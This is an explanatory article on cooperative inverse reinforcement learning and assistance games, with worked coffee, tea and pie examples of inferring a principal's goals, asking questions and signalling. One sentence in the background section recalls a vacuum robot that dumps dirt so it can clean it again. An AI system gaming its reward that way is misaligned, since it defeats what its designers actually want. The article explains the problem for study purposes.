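# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: an assistant that shares its principal's reward without knowing it

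## Background: rewards, policies and inferring a goal from behaviour

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of assistance as a game between a principal, the person who wants something, and an assistant, a machine that helps her without knowing at the start what she wants. Both players receive the same score, which depends on what the principal wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want.

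People find it hard to write their wishes down as a formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot, rewarded for cleaning up dirt, does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. If nobody can write the right reward by hand, a machine might infer it from how people behave. Research on this idea, called inverse reinforcement learning, began well before 2016, and CIRL takes most of its vocabulary from it.

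### Decisions, rewards and value

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of someone making a series of choices in a world that responds partly by chance. For example, a woman wants a hot drink. The states are the situations she can be in: nothing made yet, beans ground, or drink in hand. Her possible actions are to grind beans or make tea when nothing is made yet, and to brew coffee once the beans are ground. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. Her grinder jams one time in four, leaving her where she started, and her other actions always succeed. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

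The reward is a number for each outcome, here 1 for coffee, 0.6 for tea and 0 for anything else. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.8, a coffee counts for 0.8 if it comes one step later and 0.64 if it comes two steps later.

A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. Its value at a state is the total discounted reward she can expect if she follows it from there. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard equation for it: the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that comes after. Consider the policy of grinding until the grinder works and then brewing. Once the beans are ground, the value is 1. From the bare counter, the value V must satisfy

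V = 0.75 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 × V,

so V = 0.75. Tea brings 0.6 at once. Grinding is therefore the better choice, and the policy that begins with it is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher value. The letter Q stands for the value of taking a particular action now and acting optimally afterwards: in this kitchen Q is 0.75 for grinding and 0.6 for making tea.

### Planning run backwards

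Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas planning derives behaviour from a reward. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir restate it as determining the reward that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of what it senses and a model of the environment.

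Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities, one for each alternative action in each state, which require the observed action to be worth at least as much as the alternative. The kitchen has only one such inequality. Let c be the reward of coffee and t the reward of tea. An observer who watches the woman grind beans, and who knows her grinder and her discount factor, learns only that 0.75c ≥ t. Her true rewards, c = 1 and t = 0.6, satisfy this, but so do c = 10 and t = 6. The inequality also holds for someone to whom tea is worthless (c = 1 and t = 0) and for someone who does not care about either drink and happened to reach for the grinder (c = 0 and t = 0).

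Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this ambiguity to three causes. First, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out. Second, rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to every state, changes no decision, so giving four states rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 leads to the same behaviour as giving them 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. Third, one environment may not offer the choices that would expose real differences in what the agent values. For example, a woman's ordinary mornings do not reveal whether she quite likes tea or gets nothing from it.

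An observer who could tamper with the grinder could learn how much she values tea. With her rewards, she would give up on the grinder and make tea once it jammed five times in eight. From that switch, the observer would learn that tea is worth 0.6 of a coffee to her. Amin and Singh prove that an observer with full control over the environment can recover any non-constant reward to any desired accuracy, up to a choice of units, and that the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. They also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the largest reward was 10, and the best result from a single maze still had an error of more than 5. They concede that full control is unrealistic.

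Without such experiments, the observer needs another way to choose a reward. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb was to choose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is small, this rule assigns 1 to coffee and 0 to tea. That reward perfectly predicts the woman's usual morning, but a helper who relied on it would see no point in making her tea on the day the beans run out.

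Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the choice for machines that only need to do a task as well as an expert. Their example is highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane and much else. They doubted that they could specify the right weights for these themselves. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features like these, so the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals. A learner that matches the expert's totals therefore achieves the same value as the expert, whatever the weights are.

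The algorithm finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats these two steps until the margin is small. The guarantee holds even if the weights it finds are wrong.

This is enough for a machine that takes over the wheel on the same kind of road. But an assistant often has different abilities from the person it has watched and meets situations in which she never had to choose. Skalse and Abate show that, under the usual models of behaviour, the ambiguity does no harm while the machine uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but may do harm in a new one.

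### Beliefs and noisy choices

In Ramachandran and Amir's method, the observer keeps a probability distribution over rewards rather than choosing a single one. It starts from a prior (the distribution before any evidence) and updates it by Bayes' rule with each action it sees. In assistance problems, the unknown is the reward parameter θ (theta), which determines what the principal wants, and the distribution over θ is the assistant's belief. The prior can encode general knowledge about what people tend to want. In a planning problem, for example, it can favour rewards that are high in a few goal states and low everywhere else.

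Bayes' rule also needs to know how probable an action would be if a given θ were true. Perfect rationality is a poor answer, since people make mistakes, and a single slip would then rule out the truth for good. The usual model is a noisily rational person, also called Boltzmann-rational, who chooses better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

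P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets the amount of noise. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best action. (Some papers call β a temperature, although a higher β means less noise.) Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the exponential form. Suppose that all one knows of a person is that her choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average. The exponential rule is then the distribution that assumes the least beyond that.

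A single update shows how the pieces fit. Put a cup of coffee and a cup of tea on the table, both ready, so that grinders and discounting no longer matter. The principal prefers one of them, which is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0. The assistant does not know which she prefers and gives each possibility a probability of one half. Let β be 2. If she prefers coffee, she picks it with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. If she prefers tea, she picks coffee by mistake with probability 1 / (e² + 1), or about 0.12. She picks coffee. By Bayes' rule the new probability that she prefers coffee is

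(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

A second coffee the next day would raise it to 0.98, and a cup of tea on the third day would bring it back to 0.88. An observer who took her to be perfectly rational could not explain the tea, because neither hypothesis allows her to choose both drinks. The result also depends on the β and the prior that the assistant assumes. With β at 0.5, the first coffee would have raised the belief only to 0.62. With β at 2 and a prior of one in ten for coffee, it would have raised the belief to 0.45.

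Ramachandran and Amir also prove that an assistant with such a belief, and no more evidence to come, should act as if the average reward were the true one. After the first cup, coffee has an average reward of 0.88 and tea 0.12, so the assistant should bring coffee. Suppose it could also bring cocoa, which is worth 0.9 to her whether she prefers coffee or tea. It should then bring cocoa, even though it is certain that cocoa is not her favourite.

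Ambiguity remains however long the assistant watches, because two rewards that predict the same behaviour keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the prior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data. Under the exponential rule, for example, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish a person who cares a lot and chooses carelessly from one who cares less and chooses more carefully.

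*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the exponential rule to whole routes instead of single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. A model with noise at each turn gives the route that starts differently a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues made equally good routes equally likely by using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that matches the observed behaviour without further assumptions. They tested the method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model with noise at each turn and 72.4 per cent for one that always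 predicts the fastest route. Most of the gain over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning what drivers care about, and only a little came from applying the noise to whole routes.

Either way, the noise models human psychology only crudely, and errors in the model of the person lead to errors about what she wants. If the woman with the old grinder is impatient, with a γ of 0.5, grinding is worth only 0.43 to her, so she makes tea although she still likes coffee better. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.8 will conclude that tea is worth at least three quarters as much to her as coffee, when it is actually worth 0.6 times as much. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

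### What the observer cannot see, and what the observed person ignores

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the actor cannot see the whole state and must act on a belief about the hidden part. The hidden part may be another person's goal, in which case an action can be worth taking partly because it reveals information about that goal.

In standard IRL, only the observer has anything to learn, and the person it observes acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the demonstration-by-expert assumption. An expert demonstration is behaviour that is best for the task itself and ignores what a watcher might learn. The noisily rational model relaxes this assumption only a little. The woman may now make mistakes in getting herself a drink, but she still never opens a cupboard she doesn't need just to show a watcher where she keeps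 the spare beans.

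## The game: one shared reward, known to only one player

A person who knows that an assistant is watching and will later act on what it sees may have good reason to open that cupboard. CIRL represents such reasons by making the assistant a second player, whose learning the principal can take into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, that is, an MDP in which two players act and both receive the same reward at every step.

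### The parts of the definition

A breakfast game small enough to solve by hand can illustrate each part. In the evening, the principal may tick coffee or tea on a card, or leave the card blank. In the morning, the assistant makes her one drink.

- S is the set of world states. A state in the breakfast game records the time of day, what is on the card and which drink, if any, is on her table.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the principal, H, and to the assistant, R. She can tick coffee, tick tea or do nothing. The assistant can make coffee, make tea or do nothing.
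- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both actions. Chance plays no part at breakfast: a tick stays on the card overnight, and a drink made in the morning reaches the table. Drinks made in the evening and ticks made in the morning come to nothing.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ. Here it has two members: she prefers coffee, or she prefers tea.
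- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, a number for each combination of state, actions and parameter. (The papers use the letter R for both the assistant and the reward.) The drink she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0.6, and the trouble of ticking the card costs 0.1.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is a probability distribution over the starting state and the parameter. The card always starts blank, and the two preferences are equally likely.
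- γ is the discount factor, which can be 1 for a game that lasts one night.

### One play of the game

Play begins when chance draws a starting state and a θ from P₀. Only the principal sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and each sees the other's action. Chance then draws the next state from T, while θ stays the same.

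Suppose θ is "tea" and the principal ticks tea. Both players score −0.1 that evening. In the morning the assistant reads the card and makes tea. Both then score 1, so each ends the game with a total of 0.9.

The assistant earns these rewards without seeing them. Its policy chooses an action from the history of states and actions. The principal's policy can also use θ, but neither policy takes past rewards as an input. If the assistant could see its reward, it would learn from a 0.6 at the first breakfast that it had made the wrong drink. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the assistant see the reward, but in their variant θ may change from round to round, so yesterday's reward may not show what the principal wants today.

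Other versions change the order of moves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the principal move first in each step, so the assistant can respond to her action in the same step. The 2016 definition can also express turns if each player has an idle action for the other's turn, as in the breakfast game.

The value of a pair of policies is the expected total of discounted rewards,

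J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where the average runs over θ as well as over chance events in the world. The optimal policy pair is the one with the highest value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best that the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the principal observes θ.

### What both players know

Only the principal knows θ. Both players know everything else about the game: the states, the actions, the transition rule, the reward that each outcome would bring under each θ, and the prior over θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the principal can compute the assistant's belief about θ once the two agree on how she chooses her actions, because the assistant updates that belief only on events they both see. She needs to know this belief to judge whether teaching is worth the effort.

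A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the 2016 paper, found it strange to assume that both players know P₀, the distribution over θ, and suggested reading it as the assistant's prior belief. This reading removes the need to suppose that the principal's preferences were drawn at random. But she must still know what the assistant believes, which is a lot to expect of someone who has just started using it.

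P₀ is a joint distribution over the starting state and θ, so the assistant may learn something about θ from its first look at the kitchen. Suppose that four in five coffee drinkers own an espresso machine, but only one in five tea drinkers do. An assistant that starts with even odds and sees a machine on the counter should raise its belief in coffee to 0.8. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, draws the state and θ from separate distributions, which is simpler but leaves out this kind of evidence.

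The best source for the prior depends on its purpose. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that the maker of a product with many users could fit the prior to data, whereas someone analysing worst cases should allow for as broad a set of rewards as possible. Filan replied that the assistant will recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but cannot recover from one that excludes the truth. For example, if the principal wants cocoa and Θ contains only coffee and tea, she will not get cocoa however much she ticks.

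The definition also assumes that θ never changes and that the principal knows it from the start. It is hard to interpret θ in a way that satisfies both assumptions. What would be good for her overall may well be constant, but she may not know what that is. She probably does know how she feels today, but those feelings will change.

### Sharing a reward and copying a desire

Both players receive the principal's reward, but the assistant does not acquire her tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee as an example. People's behaviour often shows that they want coffee, especially in the morning, and a robot can learn this by IRL. If the robot then adopted the inferred reward as its own, it would want coffee for itself, when it should fetch coffee for them.

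In a fuller version that Hadfield-Menell gave Filan, a robot watches someone get up, wash her face and go for a coffee. If the robot infers her reward from her point of view and naively optimises it, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. An assistant playing a CIRL game should instead make coffee the next day while she washes, so that it is ready for her.

The reward function in the breakfast game gives a reward when the right drink is on the principal's table, so an assistant that drank the coffee itself would get none. The assistant's objective, to maximise the principal's reward, stays fixed, and only its estimate of θ changes. If it expects her to want coffee and then finds a tick next to tea on her card, it makes tea. An assistant that had adopted a desire for coffee would have no reason to look at the card.

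Hadfield-Menell regards this as a minor correction to IRL. He told Filan that the demonstration-by-expert assumption is the deeper trouble.

### Why teaching and asking pay

The reward in the breakfast game depends only on drinks and on the trouble of ticking a card. The principal has a reason to teach even though the reward contains no bonus for informing the assistant or for learning.

If she never marks the card, the assistant must guess. It will be right half the time, for an average reward of 0.8. If she always ticks the drink she prefers, she loses 0.1 in the evening but the assistant always makes the right drink, so the average is 0.9. They do better still if she ticks the card only when she wants tea and the assistant takes a blank card to mean coffee.

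| Her policy | What the assistant makes if the card is blank | Total if she prefers coffee | Total if she prefers tea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tick | Coffee, as a guess | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Always tick | Either | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tick only for tea | Coffee | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Tick only for tea | Tea | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

No pair of policies can average more than 0.95. To get the right drink every time, a coffee drinker and a tea drinker must treat the card differently, and only one of them can do so without losing reward, by leaving it blank. The opposite convention, with ticks only for coffee, also earns 0.95. If she follows one convention and the assistant expects the other but still serves any drink she ticks, they do worse than they would without a card (bottom row of the table), even though they want the same thing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call coordination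 a fundamental challenge because the players may have no common language and must learn one from each other's actions. The 2016 paper left this problem to future work.

The assistant can also have a reason to ask. Suppose there is no card, but it can ask her which drink she prefers, and the interruption reduces the reward by 0.1. If both drinks are equally likely, asking raises the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.9, so it should ask. If it already gives coffee a probability of 0.9, making coffee without asking has an expected reward of 0.96, and asking would lower that to 0.9. The two choices have equal expected reward when the more likely drink has a probability of 0.75. Above that, the assistant should make that drink without asking.

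The assistant's available actions also determine what is worth learning. An assistant that could make only coffee would gain nothing by asking about tea. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell makes the same point about a robot that mostly designs computer chips. It could learn about everything its principal values, but its best policy is to learn what matters for chips.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with research on optimal teaching, which treats efficient learning as the objective and looks for the examples that best train a learner. In a CIRL game, the human teaches only as far as doing so increases the shared reward. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a new coffee machine whose owner can either order today's drink or spend five minutes describing her general tastes. Describing her tastes makes sense only if she considers later drinks, and it wastes time if the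 machine already has that information.

But some of the behaviour that motivated the 2016 paper does not fit the game it defines. The paper describes a person showing the robot where she keeps the backup coffee, and the robot asking what the button with the steam symbol does. The robot would be learning facts about the world, but in the formal game both players already see the whole state and know how actions change it, so the robot can learn only about θ.

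### The economists' principal and agent

In the principal–agent problem in economics, a principal, such as an employer, designs incentives so that an agent, such as an employee, will act in the principal's interest. The employee has his own desires and responds to what the incentives actually reward. Hadfield-Menell repeats an example from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy in which a repair shop pays its mechanics for each completed repair, and the mechanics mislead customers about which repairs they need.

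According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, misalignment in AI arises entirely from what the principal knows and the machine does not. The machine has no prior desires, so anyone who could write down the correct reward could program it in. An employer typically cannot see how hard an employee works, whereas in CIRL the assistant cannot see what the principal wants. The principal does not need to pay the assistant to care, so her only problem is conveying what she wants.

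Hadfield-Menell compares a reward function to a contract that specifies payments for every situation that might arise. A complete contract would align the two parties perfectly, but real contracts have gaps because the people who draft them overlook possibilities, save themselves effort or cannot describe what they want in terms a court could verify. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, for instance to avoid revealing private information to the other side. One person has little reason to hide information from one machine with the same goal, but there could be a reason if a system's designer and its user wanted different things.

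All of this depends on the assistant having the principal's reward as its objective, which is true by definition in a CIRL game. If a machine came out of training with other goals, it would be more like the economists' employee, and a CIRL game would not describe it.

### A person who is part of the environment

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already described a person and an assistant who share an objective that only the person knows. In its hidden-goal MDP, the person has one of a finite set of goals, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the reward always reflects the person's point of view.

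Fern and colleagues' model differs from CIRL mainly in that its definition includes the person's policy, a fixed rule that gives the probability of each of her actions in each state, for each goal. To the assistant, she is a part of the environment that responds partly by chance. Fern and colleagues state that their model assumes a person oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs.

In the breakfast game, a person with a fixed policy of leaving the card blank would do so however much a tick would help. The assistant could still learn from what she does, and it could ask her questions if her policy covers how she answers them. But she has no incentive in this model to volunteer information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL in which θ specifies a goal. They make the person a player so that the model can account for her incentive to teach.

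The older model has the advantage that the person's policy need not be optimal in any sense. An assistant can start by assuming that she is close to rational and adjust its model of her as it watches. Fern and colleagues tested such assistants with human subjects in two game-like environments and in a tool that offered computer users shortcuts to the folder they wanted. The assistants substantially reduced the users' effort in all three. By contrast, an assistant built around the optimal pair of policies in a CIRL game depends on the principal following her policy in that pair.

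### Two names, and what the framework is for

Many researchers now call these models assistance games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, use both names for the same framework, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that assistance games first appeared under the name CIRL. Hadfield-Menell, however, told Filan that CIRL is a subclass of assistance games, intended as the simplest base case. CIRL has one principal who knows an unchanging θ, one assistant, and a world that both can see.

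*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition. It adds a set of possible observations for each player and a rule that gives the probability of each observation after each step. A CIRL game is the case in which both players always observe the full state and each other's actions. In the broader game, the spare beans can be in a cupboard that the assistant has never seen open, so showing it the inside can be useful.

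In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. Given a policy for the person, a policy for the machine and some assumptions about the environment and the possible goals, an analyst can use the framework to calculate how well the two do together. If even the optimal pair of policies leaves the assistant unsure about something that matters, the two need more interaction before anyone deploys the machine. He did not think that building the AI systems of 2021 as solutions to assistance games would by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for truly advanced systems. Better methods would not remove another limit. Hadfield-Menell notes in his dissertation that an engineer can give the assistant its half of an optimal policy pair, but can at best influence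 indirectly what the person does.

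## The baker and the sous-chef: a worked example

In the breakfast game, the assistant makes one decision, which drink to prepare, and makes it after seeing all the evidence. Most help has to start earlier. For example, someone helping with dinner can chop onions before hearing what the dish is, or can stop and ask.

This slightly larger kitchen example shows how an assistant should choose between working and asking. A baker wants an apple, blueberry or cherry pie, and her robot sous-chef does not know which. The three pies and the crust they share come from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020). The baker, the sous-chef and all the numbers are invented.

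The right pie earns a reward of 10 and a wrong one earns 0. Each step before the pie is finished subtracts 1 from the reward. Dough takes two steps and filling takes one. A question takes one step, but the baker is busy with other work and cannot answer until the third step.

| Part of the game | In the kitchen |
|---|---|
| States, S | How far the pie has got, which fruit is on the counter, whether the baker is still busy |
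| The baker's actions, Aᴴ | Get on with her own work, set out a fruit in passing, answer a question |
| The sous-chef's actions, Aᴿ | Wait, work on the dough, ask which pie she wants, add one of the three fillings |
| Transition rule, T | Two steps of work make the dough, a filling finishes the pie, and the baker is free from the third step; nothing happens by chance |
| Reward parameters, Θ | Apple, blueberry, cherry |
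| Reward, R | 10 for the pie she wants, 0 for any other, −1 per step, and −0.5 if she sets out a fruit |
| Starting distribution, P₀ | An empty counter, with each pie equally likely |
| Discount factor, γ | 1, since the cost per step already makes delay expensive |

The table puts the question and its answer in a single step. In the 2016 game both players move at the same time, so the answer would have to come one step after the question. Splitting the exchange into two half-steps at 0.5 each would give the same totals.

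### Starting before the answer

The sous-chef could make the dough and pick a filling at random. It has one chance in three of being right, so the expected total is 10/3 − 3, or 0.33. Or it could find out what the baker wants before making the dough. It would wait two steps, ask in the third and need three more to make and fill the dough. The pie is certain to be right, but the six steps reduce the total to 4.

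Without a hint from the baker, the sous-chef's best plan is to make the dough while she is busy, ask her once she is free, and then add the filling. This takes four steps and earns 6.

| Plan | Steps | Chance of the right pie | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Dough, dough, fill | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Wait, ask, then bake | Wait, wait, ask, dough, dough, fill | 1 | 4 |
| Dough first, then ask | Dough, dough, ask, fill | 1 | 6 |

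If the sous-chef knew the baker's choice from the start, the pair would earn a reward of 7. Under the best plan, not knowing lowers that reward by only 1, the penalty for asking her.

The dough is safe to make early because all three pies need it. But the gain of 2 over waiting also depends on the baker being busy. If she could answer in the first step, asking first and then baking would also take four steps.

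Work can be worth starting even when it suits only some of the possible goals. Suppose that cherry pie needs a sweet dough and the other two need a plain one. A sous-chef that makes plain dough during the first two steps will be right two times in three, for a total of 6. Otherwise it has to make new dough after the baker answers, and it ends with 4, the same as if it had waited. The average is 5.33. Throwing away the plain dough also wastes ingredients, but waiting is better only if those ingredients are worth more than 4.

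An assistant can find such actions by working out how good each one would be under each goal and averaging over its belief. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares this averaging rule with one that draws a single goal at random from the belief and follows the best plan for it. When the goal is very uncertain, the averaging rule still acts confidently to reduce the expected cost, while the random draw leads to less confident help. In the bakery, a sous-chef that drew a goal at random would make the dough and then go straight on to a filling that is probably wrong. One that averaged would make the dough and then hold off on the filling. But the averaging rule computes the value of an action under each goal as if the sous-chef would know the goal from the next step on, so once the dough is ready it rates an idle step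 as highly as a question. To recognise that asking is better than waiting, the sous-chef has to take into account that only the question will change its belief.

### When a question is worth its price

Before the sous-chef asks, the best filling it can choose has an expected value of 3.33. With the answer, it can choose one worth 10. The answer therefore adds 6.67 to the expected value, and asking subtracts 1 from the reward.

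Now suppose the baker likes all three pies almost equally, so that a wrong one is worth 9.5. A guessed pie is then worth 9.67 on average, and her answer would add only 0.33. Guessing earns 6.67 in total and asking earns 6, so the sous-chef should bake without asking, even though it is as unsure of her favourite as before.

Both cases follow from one rule. If p is the probability of the likeliest pie and w is the value of a wrong one, the sous-chef should ask when

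(1 − p)(10 − w) > 1.

The left side is what the sous-chef expects to lose by going with its best guess, and the right side is the penalty for asking. With three equally likely pies, asking is better than guessing as long as a wrong pie is worth less than 8.5. If a wrong pie is worth nothing, asking is better until the sous-chef is 90 per cent sure. The threshold of 0.75 in the breakfast game comes from the same calculation, with a smaller difference in value between the drinks and a smaller penalty for asking.

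The rule covers a single pie. If the sous-chef will bake for her every week and her favourite never changes, one answer improves every later pie. Even when a wrong pie is worth 9.5 points, the answer adds a third of a point per pie, so asking is worthwhile if there are at least four pies to come.

How much a mistake matters also depends on whether it can be undone. Fern and colleagues studied a restricted version of their model in which the person accepts an offer of help when it suits her goal and otherwise carries on without any penalty. The bakery would be similar if the baker could instantly scrape out a wrong filling and let the sous-chef try another. With three equally likely pies, the sous-chef would need one, two or three attempts, averaging two, and would earn 6 on average, the same as if it had asked. With two candidates, trying would earn 6.5 on average, which is better than asking.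 With four, it would earn 5.5, which is worse. Trial and error can therefore replace a question when there are few candidates and mistakes are easy to reverse, but not in the original example, where a filled pie is final.

### Cherries on the counter

So far the baker has only answered questions. She cannot stop to talk during the first two steps, but she could set out the cherries as she walks past the counter, which takes 0.5 off the total. If the sous-chef takes the cherries to mean cherry pie, it can fill the dough in the third step without asking, and the total is 10 − 3 − 0.5 = 6.5.

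She gains by doing this, because half a point of her own effort saves a question that costs a whole one. She would gain nothing by it in the kitchen where a wrong pie is worth 9.5. There the sous-chef would have guessed anyway, for an expected 6.67, and the signal would bring the total down to 6.5. (As with the card at breakfast, the two could save a little more by agreeing that an empty counter stands for one of the pies.)

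This also gives the sous-chef a reason not to ask too early. It doesn't need an answer until the dough is ready, and by then the baker may have walked past with the fruit.

The total depends on how the sous-chef interprets the cherries. If it ignores them and asks as usual, the baker has wasted her effort and the total is 5.5. If it learned its job in a kitchen where cherries were the garnish for apple pies, it takes them to mean apple, sees no need to ask and bakes the wrong pie, for a total of −3.5. A sous-chef that ignored the baker entirely and guessed would have averaged 0.33. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that, in general, if a person encodes her preferences in one way and the machine decodes them in another, there is no limit to how badly the machine may do, and that with many codes a small change would make it work against her.

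Cherries on a counter are a fairly safe signal because a baker who wants cherry pie has to get the cherries out at some point anyway. Even so, they may be there for some other reason. Suppose that a baker who wants cherry pie always sets out cherries, and that one who wants another pie does so one time in ten, perhaps for a cake. By Bayes' rule the probability of cherry pie is then

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.1) = 0.83.

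This probability is below the threshold of 0.9, so the sous-chef should still ask. If stray cherries turned up only one time in twenty, the probability would be 0.91 and it should bake. The baker has to make this calculation too. If she expects the sous-chef to ask regardless, she should leave the cherries where they are and wait for the question, which gives a total of 6 instead of 5.5.

Researchers have built assistants that use evidence of this kind. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), a principal in a simple computer game knows whether the pair should collect lemons or plums, and the assistant has to work it out by watching her. After 40,000 training steps with a simulated principal, it inferred the right fruit and coordinated with her, and it could then do the same with human players. *NOPA* (2023) describes a household helper that infers a person's goal from her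 past actions. Its reward is the probability that the current state satisfies her goal, minus a penalty for the helper's own action, which is close to the scoring in the bakery example. Both assistants can learn from what the person does for her own purposes, even if she isn't trying to communicate.

### Learning first, or learning while helping

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* uses the pies to compare two designs for a helpful machine. Rohin Shah, its first author, explained the comparison on the podcast TalkRL. The first design, reward learning, has two separate modules. One estimates what the person wants, possibly as a probability distribution over rewards, and the other then acts to maximise the expected reward under that estimate. The second design, assistance, does both jobs in a single module, like the assistant in a CIRL game, and learns about θ when it expects that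 to help.

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. An assistive robot can plan to make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask which filling she wants and add it. A reward learner cannot form this plan because only its learning module can ask questions and only its acting module can bake. In the bakery, it would have to finish learning before it started baking, so it would earn 4 where an assistant earns 6.

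Shah and his co-authors define reward learning and assistance mathematically and show that reward learning is equivalent to assistance in two phases, with all the communication first and all the action afterwards. An assistant without this restriction can follow any plan that a reward learner can, so the best assistant can never do worse than the best reward learner.

That conclusion is secure, but it doesn't establish the size of the advantage. If the baker is free from the start, the two designs tie at 6. Assistance does better when useful work can begin before the information is available, or when new evidence arrives during the work.

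Letting the two modules take turns, with ten steps of learning, then ten of acting, and so on, does not work, according to Shah, who said that he and his co-authors discussed the idea because people often suggested it. Suppose the acting module goes first. If its turn lasts two steps, it makes the dough, the learning module asks its question, and the pair happen to follow the best plan. If its turn lasts three steps, it makes the dough and adds a random filling, because its planning does not account for the coming answer, only for the downside of leaving the pie unfinished. The outcome depends on a timetable that neither module can adjust to suit the pie.

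A second benefit is that an assistant asks more relevant questions. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn its owner's reward. It sensibly begins by asking when she likes to eat dinner, but later asks what colour she would paint her house and where she would prefer to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. These are all real facts about her preferences, so a module whose only job is to learn θ has no reason to leave them out. An assistant would ask about aliens only if it had some reason to expect them.

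Suppose that θ also records which of four jams the baker likes best, each equally likely, and that there is no jam in the kitchen. Asking about jam would resolve 2 bits of uncertainty, while asking about pie would resolve only about 1.6. A learner that always picked the most informative question would therefore ask about jam first, at a penalty of 1, even though the answer cannot change what it bakes. A more careful reward learner could rate questions by how much they improve later decisions, but it would need to predict which decisions will come up. In Shah's account, only the part of the system that plans the actions can supply that prediction.

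The third benefit is that an assistant can learn from what a person does while it is helping her. Shah describes a robot that starts in the kitchen with something obviously useful, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. When it notices the person collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward learner could watch her bake a pie from start to finish and help the next time. The assistant can help with the pie she is making now, if it understands enough about kitchens and what people tend to want.

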